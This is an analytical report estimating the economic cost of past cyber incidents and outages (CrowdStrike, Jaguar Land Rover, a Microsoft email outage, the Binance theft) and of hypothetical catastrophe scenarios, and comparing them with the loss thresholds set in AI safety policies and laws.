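CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" and objected that the researchers had not confirmed with the hospitals that the unresponsive systems ran Windows, had Falcon installed or were really down. These criticisms are fair, because a system may fail to respond for many reasons. Parametrix monitors about 6,000 technology companies, and around 300 report some interruption on a normal working day. On 19 July, 700 did, so more than 40 per cent of those 700 might have had a problem anyway. Microsoft's Azure cloud service had also failed in the central United States on 18 July, and Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft called its Azure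 problems unrelated to the update. Some hospital systems may have stopped responding because of the Azure outage.

But the study could also have missed disruptions. It could not easily detect services behind firewalls or in the cloud, and it left out hospitals that don't use Epic. A hospital could have lost every computer on its wards while its public website kept working. The 45,000 machines that crashed at Mass General Brigham are evidence that the outage did disrupt hospitals, but the exact number of hospitals is uncertain, so "several hundred" is a safer description than 759.

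The study did not examine what happened to patients. Most hospitals probably suffered less than they would have in a ransomware attack, after which patient numbers can take weeks to recover. However, when a single hospital is attacked, its neighbours take in many of the patients it can't treat, and in July 2024 the outage might have disrupted the neighbours too.

### The accident as a calibration point

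The outage is the best evidence of how many organisations one product can disrupt at once. NotPetya also began with a software update from a trusted supplier, but few companies outside Ukraine had a reason to install the software, M.E.Doc. Nearly 60 per cent of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, and Falcon ran in the most sensitive part of their computers. Guy Carpenter notes that most software suppliers don't have this kind of access, so only a few products could cause a similar failure.

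Differences between customers' systems limited the damage. Apple and Linux computers kept working, and fewer than half of CrowdStrike's Fortune 500 customers seem to have suffered a measurable disruption. Parametrix found that software companies were among the least affected because they mostly run Linux. If their systems had failed too, the outage would have spread to many of their customers. Parametrix has recorded cloud failures that interrupted more than 1,000 of the technology companies it monitors, compared with 700 on the day of the CrowdStrike outage. Hospitals, by contrast, tend to be less exposed to cloud failures. The outage is therefore a poor guide to who would suffer if a shared online service failed.

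The outage is an even poorer guide to how long an attack could last. The update did not destroy or encrypt any data, so a repaired computer still had all its files. CrowdStrike found the fault within 78 minutes and could tell customers how to fix it the same day, and no attacker was trying to stop them. UnitedHealth, by contrast, had to rebuild much of Change Healthcare's network.

In the loss formula, the number of organisations affected, N, was very large, but the duration d and the repair cost R were small for most victims. The loss would be far larger if d were raised to the weeks that Change Healthcare's customers endured. But those customers were waiting for one company to rebuild its systems, whereas CrowdStrike's customers could each begin repairs on their own. A forecaster who combines the CrowdStrike outage's reach with the Change outage's duration needs to explain what would keep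 thousands of separate organisations from recovering for weeks.

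## Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 and the Microsoft outage of November 2026

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was the most expensive cyber event in British history, at an estimated £1.9 billion. In November 2026 a fault at Microsoft left customers around the world without email for about a day, at an estimated cost of $7 billion. NotPetya still holds the record for economic loss, at $10 billion, or about $13 billion in 2025 dollars. But the Microsoft outage probably interrupted more people's work at once than any earlier event.

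### Five weeks without cars

JLR shut down its computer systems in late August 2025 after attackers broke in. Production stopped worldwide, including at the British plants in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton (Wells, 2025). The British factories made no cars for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, while Business Today's *Jaguar Land Rover hack triggers £1.9 billion economic loss* (2025) puts the stoppage at nearly six weeks. Both may be right, because teiss reported that JLR restarted its plants in phases from early October. Forecasts made in October put full recovery in January 2026.

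The £1.9 billion estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, the British body that grades cyber events. It covers only losses in Britain, at JLR and more than 5,000 other organisations. JLR bears over half of those losses.

The Centre's estimate implies that JLR's share of the loss was more than £950 million, which is plausible. The company's sales were about £29 billion in the year before the attack, or £79 million a day, so five weeks without production held back cars worth roughly £2.8 billion. Carmakers buy in most of what goes into a car. If JLR's own value added was a quarter to a third of its sales, it lost £700 million to £900 million of output before paying for any repairs. The comparison is rough because JLR's sales figure includes cars built abroad.

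Catching up is harder after a long stoppage than after a short one. A plant working extra Saturdays can make up for a one-day outage within a week, but it would need 25 Saturdays, or about half a year, to make up for the 25 weekdays lost here. The Centre published its estimate in October 2025, before anyone could know how much of the missing output JLR would recover.

The other organisations lost less than £950 million between them, an average of under £190,000 each. Downstream loss was smaller than direct loss, whereas Crosignani and colleagues calculated that NotPetya's downstream loss was four times its direct loss. They also found no significant effect on the NotPetya victims' suppliers, but NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) reports that JLR's suppliers and dealers suffered. A firm that makes seats for one model of car can't sell them to another carmaker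 while production is stopped.

The British government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. Like UnitedHealth's loans to hospitals, the loan kept businesses running and isn't part of the loss. The Centre's method normally counts extortion payments, but its JLR estimate leaves out any ransom, according to ITPro. If JLR did pay criminals abroad, that raised the cost to Britain but not to the world.

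The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost $2.55 billion, less than the $3.09 billion that UnitedHealth alone reported for the Change Healthcare attack and about a fifth as much as NotPetya after inflation. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose collective of hackers. There is no public evidence that AI played a part.

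### A hurricane scale for cyber events

The Centre modelled its categories on the severity scales for natural disasters. Its analysts add up six kinds of cost, including lost business and supply chain disruption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. They also estimate how many people the event affected, and the category depends on both figures. The JLR hack was a Category 3 event on the five-point scale, in the band for losses of £1 billion to £5 billion.

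In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) urges policymakers in the United States and elsewhere to copy the model, because it gives the public an impartial assessment soon after an attack. This would be a clear improvement, because the Centre names the costs it counts and gives a range. The White House never explained how it arrived at its $10 billion estimate for NotPetya, and Cyence explained little about its $8 billion estimate for WannaCry.

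The range for JLR was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, which is surprisingly narrow for an estimate outsiders made about two weeks after the factories began to reopen. The true uncertainty was wider, since the Centre warned that the loss could be higher if the attack had seriously affected production-line systems or if recovery was unexpectedly delayed.

The comparison with hurricanes is also imperfect, because a hurricane's category depends on its wind speed, while the Centre grades the harm an event causes. A Category 5 storm that stays at sea is still Category 5 even if it harms nobody. On the Centre's scale, a simple break-in at a badly prepared company can rank above a sophisticated attack that its victims survive easily, so the category is a poor guide to how capable the attackers were.

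The scale isn't much help with worst cases either, because its highest cost band starts at £5 billion, about 0.17 per cent of Britain's annual output of roughly £3 trillion. Events costing £6 billion and £200 billion would fall into the same band. The lowest band starts at £100 million, just above the £92 million that WannaCry cost the English health service, though losses elsewhere in Britain might have taken WannaCry's total past £100 million.

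### A day without email

The Microsoft outage began shortly before 1 pm New York time on Thursday 12 November 2026. Ehsan (2026) reports in *We Let the World Down* that services stayed largely down for nearly 24 hours, through the Asian and European working days. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said service in the United States returned before the stock market opened on Friday. Microsoft restored the last regions on 14 November.

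*Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports that the risk modeller CyberCube counts about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in total. The durations of 18, 24 and 38 hours are compatible because some customers regained partial service long before the last ones regained full service.

The outage took down Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, along with Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and the AI assistant Copilot, and many people used the telephone instead. Government offices in several countries, including the United States, Japan and Australia, lost services, trading firms were held up and airlines' communications were affected, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares ‘Code Red’ After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), a Reuters report. SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026) mentions trouble in 74 countries,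 including at banks, courts and online classes.

Jason Henderson, a Microsoft executive, told his engineers in a memo that so many customers had never been without email for so long. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate to them, so the memo is good evidence that the outage was a record for the company.

### What went wrong

Microsoft found no malicious activity. It first traced the failure to a problem during an earlier upgrade of network capacity, and later blamed a "scalability defect" in Windows, a fault that appears only under heavy load. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July without noticing it. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists three causes that the company gave: a recent update to the servers, a bug that overwhelmed them, and reduced capacity because of an unrelated problem. These accounts are consistent if the bug was harmless while there was spare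 capacity.

Microsoft also said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. The company sells such agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but no public evidence contradicts it.

The repair was slow partly because the engineers struggled to understand what was happening. A second executive, Amanda Silver, described a "fog of war" in which engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats, while the diagnostic data they needed was scattered over several internal systems. Microsoft now aims to resolve incidents worldwide within an hour and plans to use AI agents to help diagnose faults.

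Henderson had already complained that urgent fixes took too long to reach every server. In another recent incident, a fix had taken five to six days. CrowdStrike had the opposite problem in 2024, when it sent a faulty file to all its customers at once. Releasing changes slowly limits the damage from a bad update, but gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw that the supplier already knows how to fix.

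Microsoft's outage affected far more customers than Change Healthcare's, but in both cases they had to wait for a single company to make the repairs. Microsoft's customers waited a day instead of weeks because nobody had destroyed anything. The outage is therefore the best precedent for the sudden loss of a service that much of the world's office work depends on, but a poor guide to how long a deliberate attack on such a service might last.

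### Where the $7 billion comes from

The largest cost estimate, from Anderson Economic Group, a Michigan research firm that specialises in strikes and other business disruptions, put worldwide losses to businesses and users at about $7 billion. The group estimated that about 420 million people were affected, according to CFi.CN's *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026), a Chinese summary of its report. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) gives the group's total for November's technology failures in the United States as more than $6 billion.

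| Estimate | Made by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $7 billion | Anderson Economic Group | Loss to businesses and users worldwide |
| Over $200 million | Microsoft | Its own lost revenue |
| Nearly $500 million | Jordan Novet of CNBC | Microsoft's possible lost revenue |
| Under $100 million, at most $350 million | CyberCube | Insured loss worldwide |
| $300 million to $500 million | Morningstar DBRS, a rating agency | Insured loss worldwide |
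| $700 million | Acrisure, an insurance broker | Insured loss |

Microsoft's lost revenue should not be added to the $7 billion. Althoff said the company would have to pay the credits it owes customers when its services are down for too long, and those credits are a transfer from Microsoft to its customers.

Divided among 420 million people, $7 billion is about $17 each, or roughly 20 minutes of an American employee's time. That seems modest for the loss of a day's email, but the total depends heavily on the number of people counted. There are close to 420 million paid business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, so the count may include nearly everyone the outage could have reached, whether or not they needed to send an email that day. Haranas counts only "hundreds of thousands of users, if not more", which is surely too low.

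The division of losses between countries is odd. According to CFi.CN, the group attributes $6.1 billion of American losses to the Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights on 13 November. The halt accounts for $1.9 billion. That leaves $4.2 billion for the American part of the Microsoft outage and only $2.8 billion for the rest of the world. Yet the United States mostly lost one afternoon, while Asia and Europe lost most of a working day. Higher American wages explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

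As with the early email worms, much of the work was probably only delayed, and the $7 billion estimate may include it. If people later made up half of the lost work, the true loss would be nearer $3.5 billion. Kevin Sylwester, an economist at Southern Illinois University, told SIU News that the overall effect would be small if activity rebounded the next day, and he doubted that anyone would find a dip in the economic data for mid-November. Even a permanent loss of $7 billion would be only about 2 per cent of the world's daily output of roughly $330 billion.

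General estimates of what outages cost don't help check the $7 billion total. Haranas cites a survey by New Relic, a software company, that puts the average cost of a serious outage at $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, an 18-hour outage would cost a company $33 million, and about 210 companies would account for the whole total, so most of Microsoft's customers must have lost far less.

Anderson Economic Group's own earlier figures are a better test. Techeconomy reported in 2024 that the group had put the cost of the CrowdStrike outage at $1 billion. The group's two estimates imply that the Microsoft outage cost seven times as much, although the CrowdStrike outage crashed check-in desks and hospital computers that staff had to repair by hand. The early $1 billion estimate was almost certainly too low. Parametrix later estimated $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone, and its chief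 executive gave Reuters a worldwide figure of about $15 billion, according to TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*. The $15 billion figure would put the CrowdStrike outage above NotPetya, but it is a round number with much less support than the Fortune 500 estimate.

### Why insurers expect to pay so little

If the total loss were $7 billion, the insured loss of $100 million to $700 million would be 1 to 10 per cent of it. CISA put the insured share at 13 to 17 per cent for the cloud failure that Lloyd's imagined in 2017. Applying those shares to the insurers' figures gives an economic loss of $0.6 billion to $5.4 billion, which suggests that the total was below $7 billion.

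It does so only weakly, because there are good reasons for the insured share to be low. Policies covering failures at outside suppliers commonly have a waiting period of eight to twelve hours. For an office in New York, that period ended between 9 pm on Thursday and 1 am on Friday, and the service was working again before the stock market opened. Many American companies would have had no working hours left to claim for. CyberCube also notes that most of the reported harm was inconvenience and lost productivity, for which workarounds were widely available.

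The reinsurance broker Marsh Re expected claims mainly from companies that relied on Microsoft 365 for work that was urgent or directly brought in revenue. A trading firm that missed a deal can show a loss, but a company whose staff spent the afternoon waiting for email usually can't, even though it paid their wages.

### The flight stop of 13 November

On Friday 13 November, while Microsoft was still restoring its services, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. The two failures appear to have been separate. According to a headline that Haranas links to, the technology company L3Harris attributed the halt to an incompatibility between two types of network router, an explanation that involves neither AI nor an attack.

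Anderson Economic Group explained this estimate in much more detail. According to WHMI's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*, the group counted delayed and cancelled flights from Friday to Monday and subtracted the number expected on normal days. It then valued the passengers' lost time and added what they spent on hotels, meals and transport.

| Cost to passengers | Amount |
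|---|---|
| Lost time and expenses after cancellations | $1.3 billion |
| Abandoned trips | At least $240 million |
| Delays | $378 million |
| Total | Over $1.9 billion |

Airlines cancelled 20,000 flights over the four days. At 130 passengers a flight, that is 2.6 million people, so the cancellations cost about $600 per passenger. This is plausible for someone who loses a day or two and pays for a hotel. At that rate, the cost to Delta's passengers in 2024 could have been three times the $180 million estimated earlier.

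The group calls its estimate conservative because it values an abandoned trip at what the trip would have cost, and most trips are worth more than that to the traveller. The estimate also excludes airlines' losses. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that the four largest American airlines would lose at least $345 million (Vasile, 2026, *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars*). The two figures total about $2.3 billion, but this may count some money twice, since a refund is a loss to the airline and a gain to the passenger. Neither estimate includes losses to employers whose staff missed meetings or to companies waiting for air freight.

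Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the flight stop had cost the economy "billions of dollars", according to Claims Journal's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost ‘Billions of Dollars,’ Duffy Says* (2026). The two estimates are barely high enough to support "billions" in the plural.

### The second-costliest month of the century?

Anderson Economic Group ranked November 2026 as the second-costliest month of the century, CBS News reported. The ranking makes sense only for failures in technology and infrastructure, because Hurricane Ida alone cost more than $65 billion in 2021, over ten times the American losses the group counted for November. It also holds only by the group's own estimates. If mi2g's figures for the email worms were right, several months in 2003 and 2004 would rank far higher.

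For comparison, the group puts the direct loss from the August 2003 blackout at $10.7 billion, adjusted for inflation. That blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. The $6.1 billion for November 2026 is a little over half as much.

The blackout's $10.7 billion is an inflation-adjusted figure, equal to about $6 billion in 2003 prices. American output, before adjusting for inflation, has nearly tripled since then, so a loss equal to the same share of the economy would now be about $17 billion. By that measure, the failures of November 2026 were only about a third as costly as the blackout, which shows how much more damage a loss of electricity does than a loss of email.

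### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The amount is close to the $6.1 billion that Anderson Economic Group counted for the United States in November, but the two figures measure different things. The theft transferred assets and destroyed little output. Its economic loss is the cost of investigating it, tightening security and dealing with any interruption to trading, which is probably a small fraction of $6.3 billion. The theft can still do harm, since a government under sanctions can spend the money on weapons.

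AI did play a part in this case. Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, according to a November 2026 report in Futurism. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is therefore better evidence that a company's AI tools can be a weak point than that AI makes attackers more capable.

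### The supermarket refrigerators

The cyberattacks on European supermarkets in October 2026 did much less financial damage but had physical effects. In France, they forced refrigerators to shut down at 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and almost 100 Coopérative U shops, according to Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026). Paris prosecutors confirmed the attack and indicated that it had caused fires.

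Even if each of 300 shops had thrown away €100,000 of food, the loss would have been only €30 million. A fire could cost far more than the food, but the chains have not published a total.

The largest reported figure comes from Ahold Delhaize, a grocery company that also suffered a cyberattack in October. *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company expected the attack to reduce its fourth-quarter sales by €200 million to €250 million. This attack may not have been part of the same campaign, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of the refrigerator attacks. It also overstates the loss to the economy, because customers who found one supermarket closed or half empty mostly bought their food at another, and a grocer's sales are much larger than the value it adds.

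No one has established whether AI helped the attackers. The attacks are useful for calibration mainly because of the fires. In the other cases, most of the damage came from computers that stopped working, and the equipment around them survived. Replacing burnt equipment takes longer than reinstalling software, so a similar attack on expensive or scarce machinery could cause a much longer interruption.

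## Loss figures attached to hypothetical catastrophes, 2015 to 2026

The best-known loss figure for a hypothetical cyber catastrophe comes from *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a study by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies for Lloyd's of London. In its scenario, hackers burn out power-station generators in the north-eastern United States, at a cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Estimates for other hypothetical attacks range from $500 million to $16 trillion, and AI policies and bills set loss thresholds from $500 million to hundreds of billions of dollars. Much of the difference comes from which losses each figure includes.

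### A blackout in 15 states

In the Lloyd's scenario, attackers plant malware in the control rooms of power stations and leave it there for months. On a summer day, the malware disables safety systems and rapidly opens and closes the generators' circuit breakers, which damages the generators by throwing them out of step with the grid. Fifty of the region's 676 large generators fail, and the grid collapses across 15 states and Washington, DC, leaving 93 million people without power. Companies keep undamaged generators switched off until they understand the cause, much as Colonial stopped a working pipeline. About half of the area has power again within three days, but some places go without it for two weeks. In two harsher versions the outage lasts longer, and in the worst the attack destroys 100 generators.

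| Version | Time to restore 90% of power | "Direct" loss | Output lost over five years | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 2 weeks | $61 billion | $243 billion | $21 billion |
| Middle | 3 weeks | $130 billion | $544 billion | $40 billion |
| Worst | 4 weeks | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $71 billion |

Lloyd's calls the losses of everyone who goes without electricity "direct". Only the power companies' own systems fail, and in the mildest version these companies lose only about $1.2 billion in sales. Nearly all of the $61 billion is therefore downstream loss, as the term is used for the past events.

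*Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) shows how the modellers calculated the loss. Adding up the share of the region without power each day gives the equivalent of 3.78 days of total blackout, or about 1 per cent of a year. The region uses 951 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, so about 9.9 TWh goes undelivered. The modellers multiplied each industry's share of this by the value of a unit of electricity to that industry. Shops and wholesalers, for example, go without 0.387 TWh worth $37.08 per kilowatt-hour, a loss of $14.35 billion.

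The values come from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria and apply to outages of up to 48 hours. Real blackouts vary widely in length and cost. The appendix mentions a two-month blackout in central Auckland in 1998 that cost $56 million and a two-minute one in Taiwan that cost $11 million, largely because of one plastics factory.

Lloyd's estimate of $61 billion in direct losses is high for a blackout of this length. The region produced about $5 trillion a year, or $13.6 billion a day, so losing all production for 3.78 days would cost $51 billion. Lloyd's assigns $7.5 billion of its estimate to households, and the remaining $53 billion makes almost no allowance for backup generators or for work that companies catch up on later.

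The five-year figure comes from a separate model of the whole economy. The modellers assumed the blackout would stop all exports from the affected area and halve its consumption and labour productivity. The area has 29.5 per cent of the country's people, so halving its consumption for 3.78 days reduces national consumption for the quarter by 0.61 per cent. They also assumed a 5 per cent fall in market confidence, or 20 per cent in the worst version. They then added up the gap between American output with and without the attack until the economy had caught up, which took less than three years.

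The $243 billion already includes the initial damage, so adding the two figures would count that damage twice. It also includes purchases and investments that people far from the blackout put off a year later because they were nervous. Maersk's $300 million loss from NotPetya includes no such postponed spending. The $61 billion is better to compare with the economic loss from a past event, because both kinds of loss stop accumulating soon after service returns.

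### How likely did Lloyd's think it was?

Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but placed it within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to survive. The appendix analyses 1,102 American outages from 2002 to 2014, and some of the largest entries are clearly wrong. One lists a July 2012 thunderstorm as cutting off 148.8 million customers, although the affected region and its neighbour together have only 93 million people. It also lists 320,000 megawatts of lost capacity, although the two regions' combined peak demand was about 190,000. Somebody probably entered the number of customers, 320,000, as megawatts, and the modellers then estimated the number of customers from that figure.

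The entries for several other storms that summer have the same problem. From these data, the appendix estimates the 1-in-200-year outage at 178 TWh, more than two months of the region's consumption. The entry for the August 2003 blackout is only 1.8 TWh. The faulty record makes a loss of 9.9 TWh look much less extreme than it is.

The engineering is more careful. Specialists reviewed the scenario, and it includes obstacles for the attackers, such as protective relays that defeat the attack in 57 per cent of the control rooms the attackers enter. Lloyd's left out the technical details to avoid helping real attackers, so outsiders can't easily check the scenario.

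### From $53 billion to $3.5 trillion

Two years later, Lloyd's worked on two global scenarios with Cyence, the firm that produced the early WannaCry loss estimates. *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (Lloyd's, 2017) put the loss from an attack on a cloud provider at $53 billion and the loss from attacks on a widely used operating system at $28.7 billion.

In October 2023, Lloyd's (2023) estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cost the world $3.5 trillion in output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The global figure is 66 times as large as the one for the cloud provider. To divide the loss between countries, Lloyd's considered how much each relied on online shopping and financial services.

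The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities.

| Version | Probability given | World output lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion (implied by the average) |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The mildest version accounts for 84 per cent of the total probability, so if such an attack happened, the loss would most likely be $2.2 trillion. The average is higher because it includes the rare extreme cases.

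It is unclear whether Lloyd's probabilities cover one year or five. Lloyd's describes them as the chances of an attack in the next five years, but it also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would have a 3.3 per cent chance of happening in any one year and about a 16 per cent chance over five. The "expected" loss of $140 billion, which weights each version's loss by its probability, could therefore cover either period.

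Lloyd's also doesn't say in its announcement how long payments would stop, so readers can't check the total with the loss formula. The Change Healthcare attack is a reason for caution because it delayed billions of dollars in payments while most medical care continued. The world would lose $3.5 trillion of output only if production and trade stopped on a large scale, and late payments alone would not cause that.

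Johansmeyer finds it hard to give either the 2015 or the 2023 figure much credibility, because the modellers had so little historical data to extrapolate from. This objection is stronger for the 2023 payments scenario than for the 2015 blackout, because power cuts have happened many times and their cost doesn't depend on whether a storm or a hacker caused them. The doubtful part of the blackout scenario is whether attackers could destroy 50 generators at once, which can't be determined from a list of past losses.

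Johansmeyer (2023) argues in *Is the Fear of Cyberwar Worse Than Cyberwar Itself?* that insurers who prepare for a $20 billion loss from cyberwar should be able to explain how it would come about. He contrasts a forecast insured loss of $26 billion with the $200 million to $300 million in cyber insurance claims that he thinks the war in Ukraine may have exposed to war exclusions. A fairly small insured loss in one war doesn't rule out a much larger one elsewhere. But his test is a good one, and the blackout scenario comes much closer to meeting it than the payments scenario.

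### One model for six attacks

Lloyd's figures are hard to compare with each other because each comes from a different method. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios*, Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2023) applied a single model, a dynamic inoperability input-output model from disaster economics, to six attacks that other studies had proposed. "Inoperability" is the share of an industry's normal output that is missing, from 0 when the industry works normally to 1 when it has stopped.

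Zhu, Avraam and Baker (2024), in *Macroeconomic models for predicting indirect impacts of disasters*, set out the standard version. In slightly simplified notation, its central equation is:

**x(tomorrow) = x(today) + k × [A × x(today) + c − x(today)]**

Here x is the list of every industry's inoperability, A is a table of the share of each industry's output that the other industries buy, and c is any fall in purchases by consumers and other final buyers. The part in brackets is the gap between the inoperability that the rest of the economy would cause in an industry and the inoperability it has now. Each day, the industry closes a fraction k of that gap.

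Suppose hospitals produce $1 billion of output a day and an attack stops 40 per cent of it. The modeller assumes 99 per cent of the damage will be gone after 14 days. The adjustment speed is the natural logarithm of 100, divided by 14, or about 0.33 a day. Inoperability, the share of output lost, falls from 40 per cent to 27 per cent after one day and 18 per cent after two. The total loss over all the days is about 1.2 days' output, or $1.2 billion.

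The loss then spreads to other industries. If medical suppliers produce $500 million a day and sell a fifth of it to hospitals, they lose a fifth of 1.2 days' output, or about $120 million. A full model makes this calculation for every pair of industries at once. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Cyberattacks as the biggest business risk* (2022), these spillovers significantly increased losses in almost all of the six scenarios.

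Eling gives the results for the United States in a later summary for actuaries.

| Scenario | Estimated American loss |
|---|---|
| Attack on hospitals and the health sector | $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion |
| Attack on several critical industries at once | $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6 billion to $34.8 billion |
| Shutdown of city government services | $23.3 billion |
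| Attack on major internet backbone providers | $1.5 billion |
| Failure of a cloud provider | $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion |

The paper's abstract gives a narrower range, $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The wider range may include results from tests with more extreme assumptions. Even $62.1 billion is only 0.3 per cent of American output, and Eling points out that Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion. He and his colleagues conclude that insurers could cover losses of this size.

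### Why the hospital estimate varies tenfold

As in the input-output estimate for NotPetya, the loss is proportional to both the recovery time and the share of output that initially stops. If the hospitals in the example took 28 days to recover, they and their suppliers would lose twice as much, and if they took 140 days, they would lose ten times as much.

Eling attributes the tenfold range for hospitals mainly to uncertainty about the speed of recovery. But he also says that recovery would take two to three weeks, and a third week would multiply the loss by only 1.5. Most of the range must come from something else, probably the share of hospital work that stops at first, which he mentions elsewhere in the summary.

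The loss depends on the shape of the recovery as well as its length. The standard model assumes that an industry recovers quickly at first and then more slowly. Zhu and colleagues trace this curve to a commission that studied electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. In the example, hospitals lose only 1.2 days of output over a 14-day recovery because most of their work returns within a few days. If 40 per cent of their work stayed stopped for the full 14 days, they would lose 5.6 days of output. Change Healthcare's clearinghouses followed the second pattern and stayed down for about a month.

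### What the model leaves out

The estimated loss for the internet backbone is surprisingly low at $1.5 billion, or about 40 minutes of American output, even though the attack cripples major providers and recovery takes about a week. The way losses spread in the model may explain this. Eling says the model tracks the effect on industries that depend on the damaged one. But the standard equations work mainly through demand, so a damaged industry buys less and its suppliers lose sales. They don't fully capture the losses of customers who can't get what they need, and customers suffer most of the harm when telecommunications fail.

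A demand-driven model would also leave out much of NotPetya's downstream loss, which fell on the victims' customers. It would suit the Jaguar Land Rover attack better, because that attack also hurt suppliers.

The cloud estimate also looks too low. Anderson Economic Group's figures imply that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 cost the United States about $4.2 billion, more than three times the model's highest estimate for a cloud failure. The loss would exceed that estimate even if people later made up half of the lost work. Lloyd's estimate for an attack on a cloud provider is $53 billion, at least 42 times the model's, but it covers the whole world. If other countries lost as much relative to their output as the United States, the model's highest estimate would rise to nearly $5 billion, still less than a tenth of Lloyd's figure.

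Other features make the estimates too high. Like other input-output models, this one allows for no substitutes. It also keeps prices fixed, and Zhu and colleagues note that models with flexible prices tend to give more optimistic results. The model measures only output, so deaths in the hospital scenario would not appear in the $62.1 billion.

Its main advantage is treating all six attacks alike, so it is more useful for ranking them than for estimating the loss from any one. Falco told The Actuary's *Emerging Cyber Risks* (2024) that AI risk was the next subject to study, but that there were not yet enough cases for a paper.

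Most other cyber scenarios are also small by the standards of disaster research. Eling and Schnell, in *The Impact of Extreme Cyber Events on Capital Markets*, report that these scenarios typically involve losses of up to 2 per cent of a country's output. Studies of extreme disasters such as world wars and financial crises look at falls in output of 15 per cent or more.

### The thresholds in AI policy

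Lloyd's estimated losses to learn what insurers might have to pay, while AI companies and legislators use loss figures to set the threshold above which a risk calls for special precautions.

| Policy | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Thousands of deaths |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | At least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties |
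| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 version | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Thousands killed or gravely injured |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | At least 100 killed or seriously injured |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |

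Anthropic offered its figures as examples of large-scale devastation, and later versions of its policy rely mainly on descriptions of what a model can do. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to harm at "severe scale" without giving a number. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the 2026 amendments aligned its definition with California's.

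If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's financial threshold is 200 times California's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, its threshold for people harmed is about 40 times California's. The gap is partly reasonable because the thresholds have different consequences. OpenAI uses its definition to decide which dangerous capabilities to track and guard against. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, which a legislature can require at a much lower level of harm.

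### Would past events have met the legal test?

Twenty-two of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list cost more than $1 billion in 2025 dollars. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by its cause and the kind of damage as well as the amount, so these losses alone don't show that one happens almost every year.

The law applies to a single incident involving a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. As far as anyone knows, none of the five main cases involved a frontier model, so none would qualify. An attack in which a person used AI for advice but made the decisions would probably not qualify either, however much it cost.

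Even if an AI model had carried out each of these events by itself, the harm would still have to be damage to or loss of property, and most of the cost of past disruptions was lost time and output. The email worms on Johansmeyer's list mostly delayed people's work. The CrowdStrike and Microsoft outages each probably cost several billion dollars, but they left customers' computers and data intact.

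NotPetya's losses are more likely to count as property damage because the attack destroyed data. Mondelez spent nearly half of its reported loss on investigating the attack and restoring its networks, and lost sales made up less than half of the initial costs Merck reported. If about half of NotPetya's direct loss of $3 billion to $5 billion went to repairs, repairs alone would exceed $1 billion. A court would still have to decide whether erasing a reusable disk counts as property damage.

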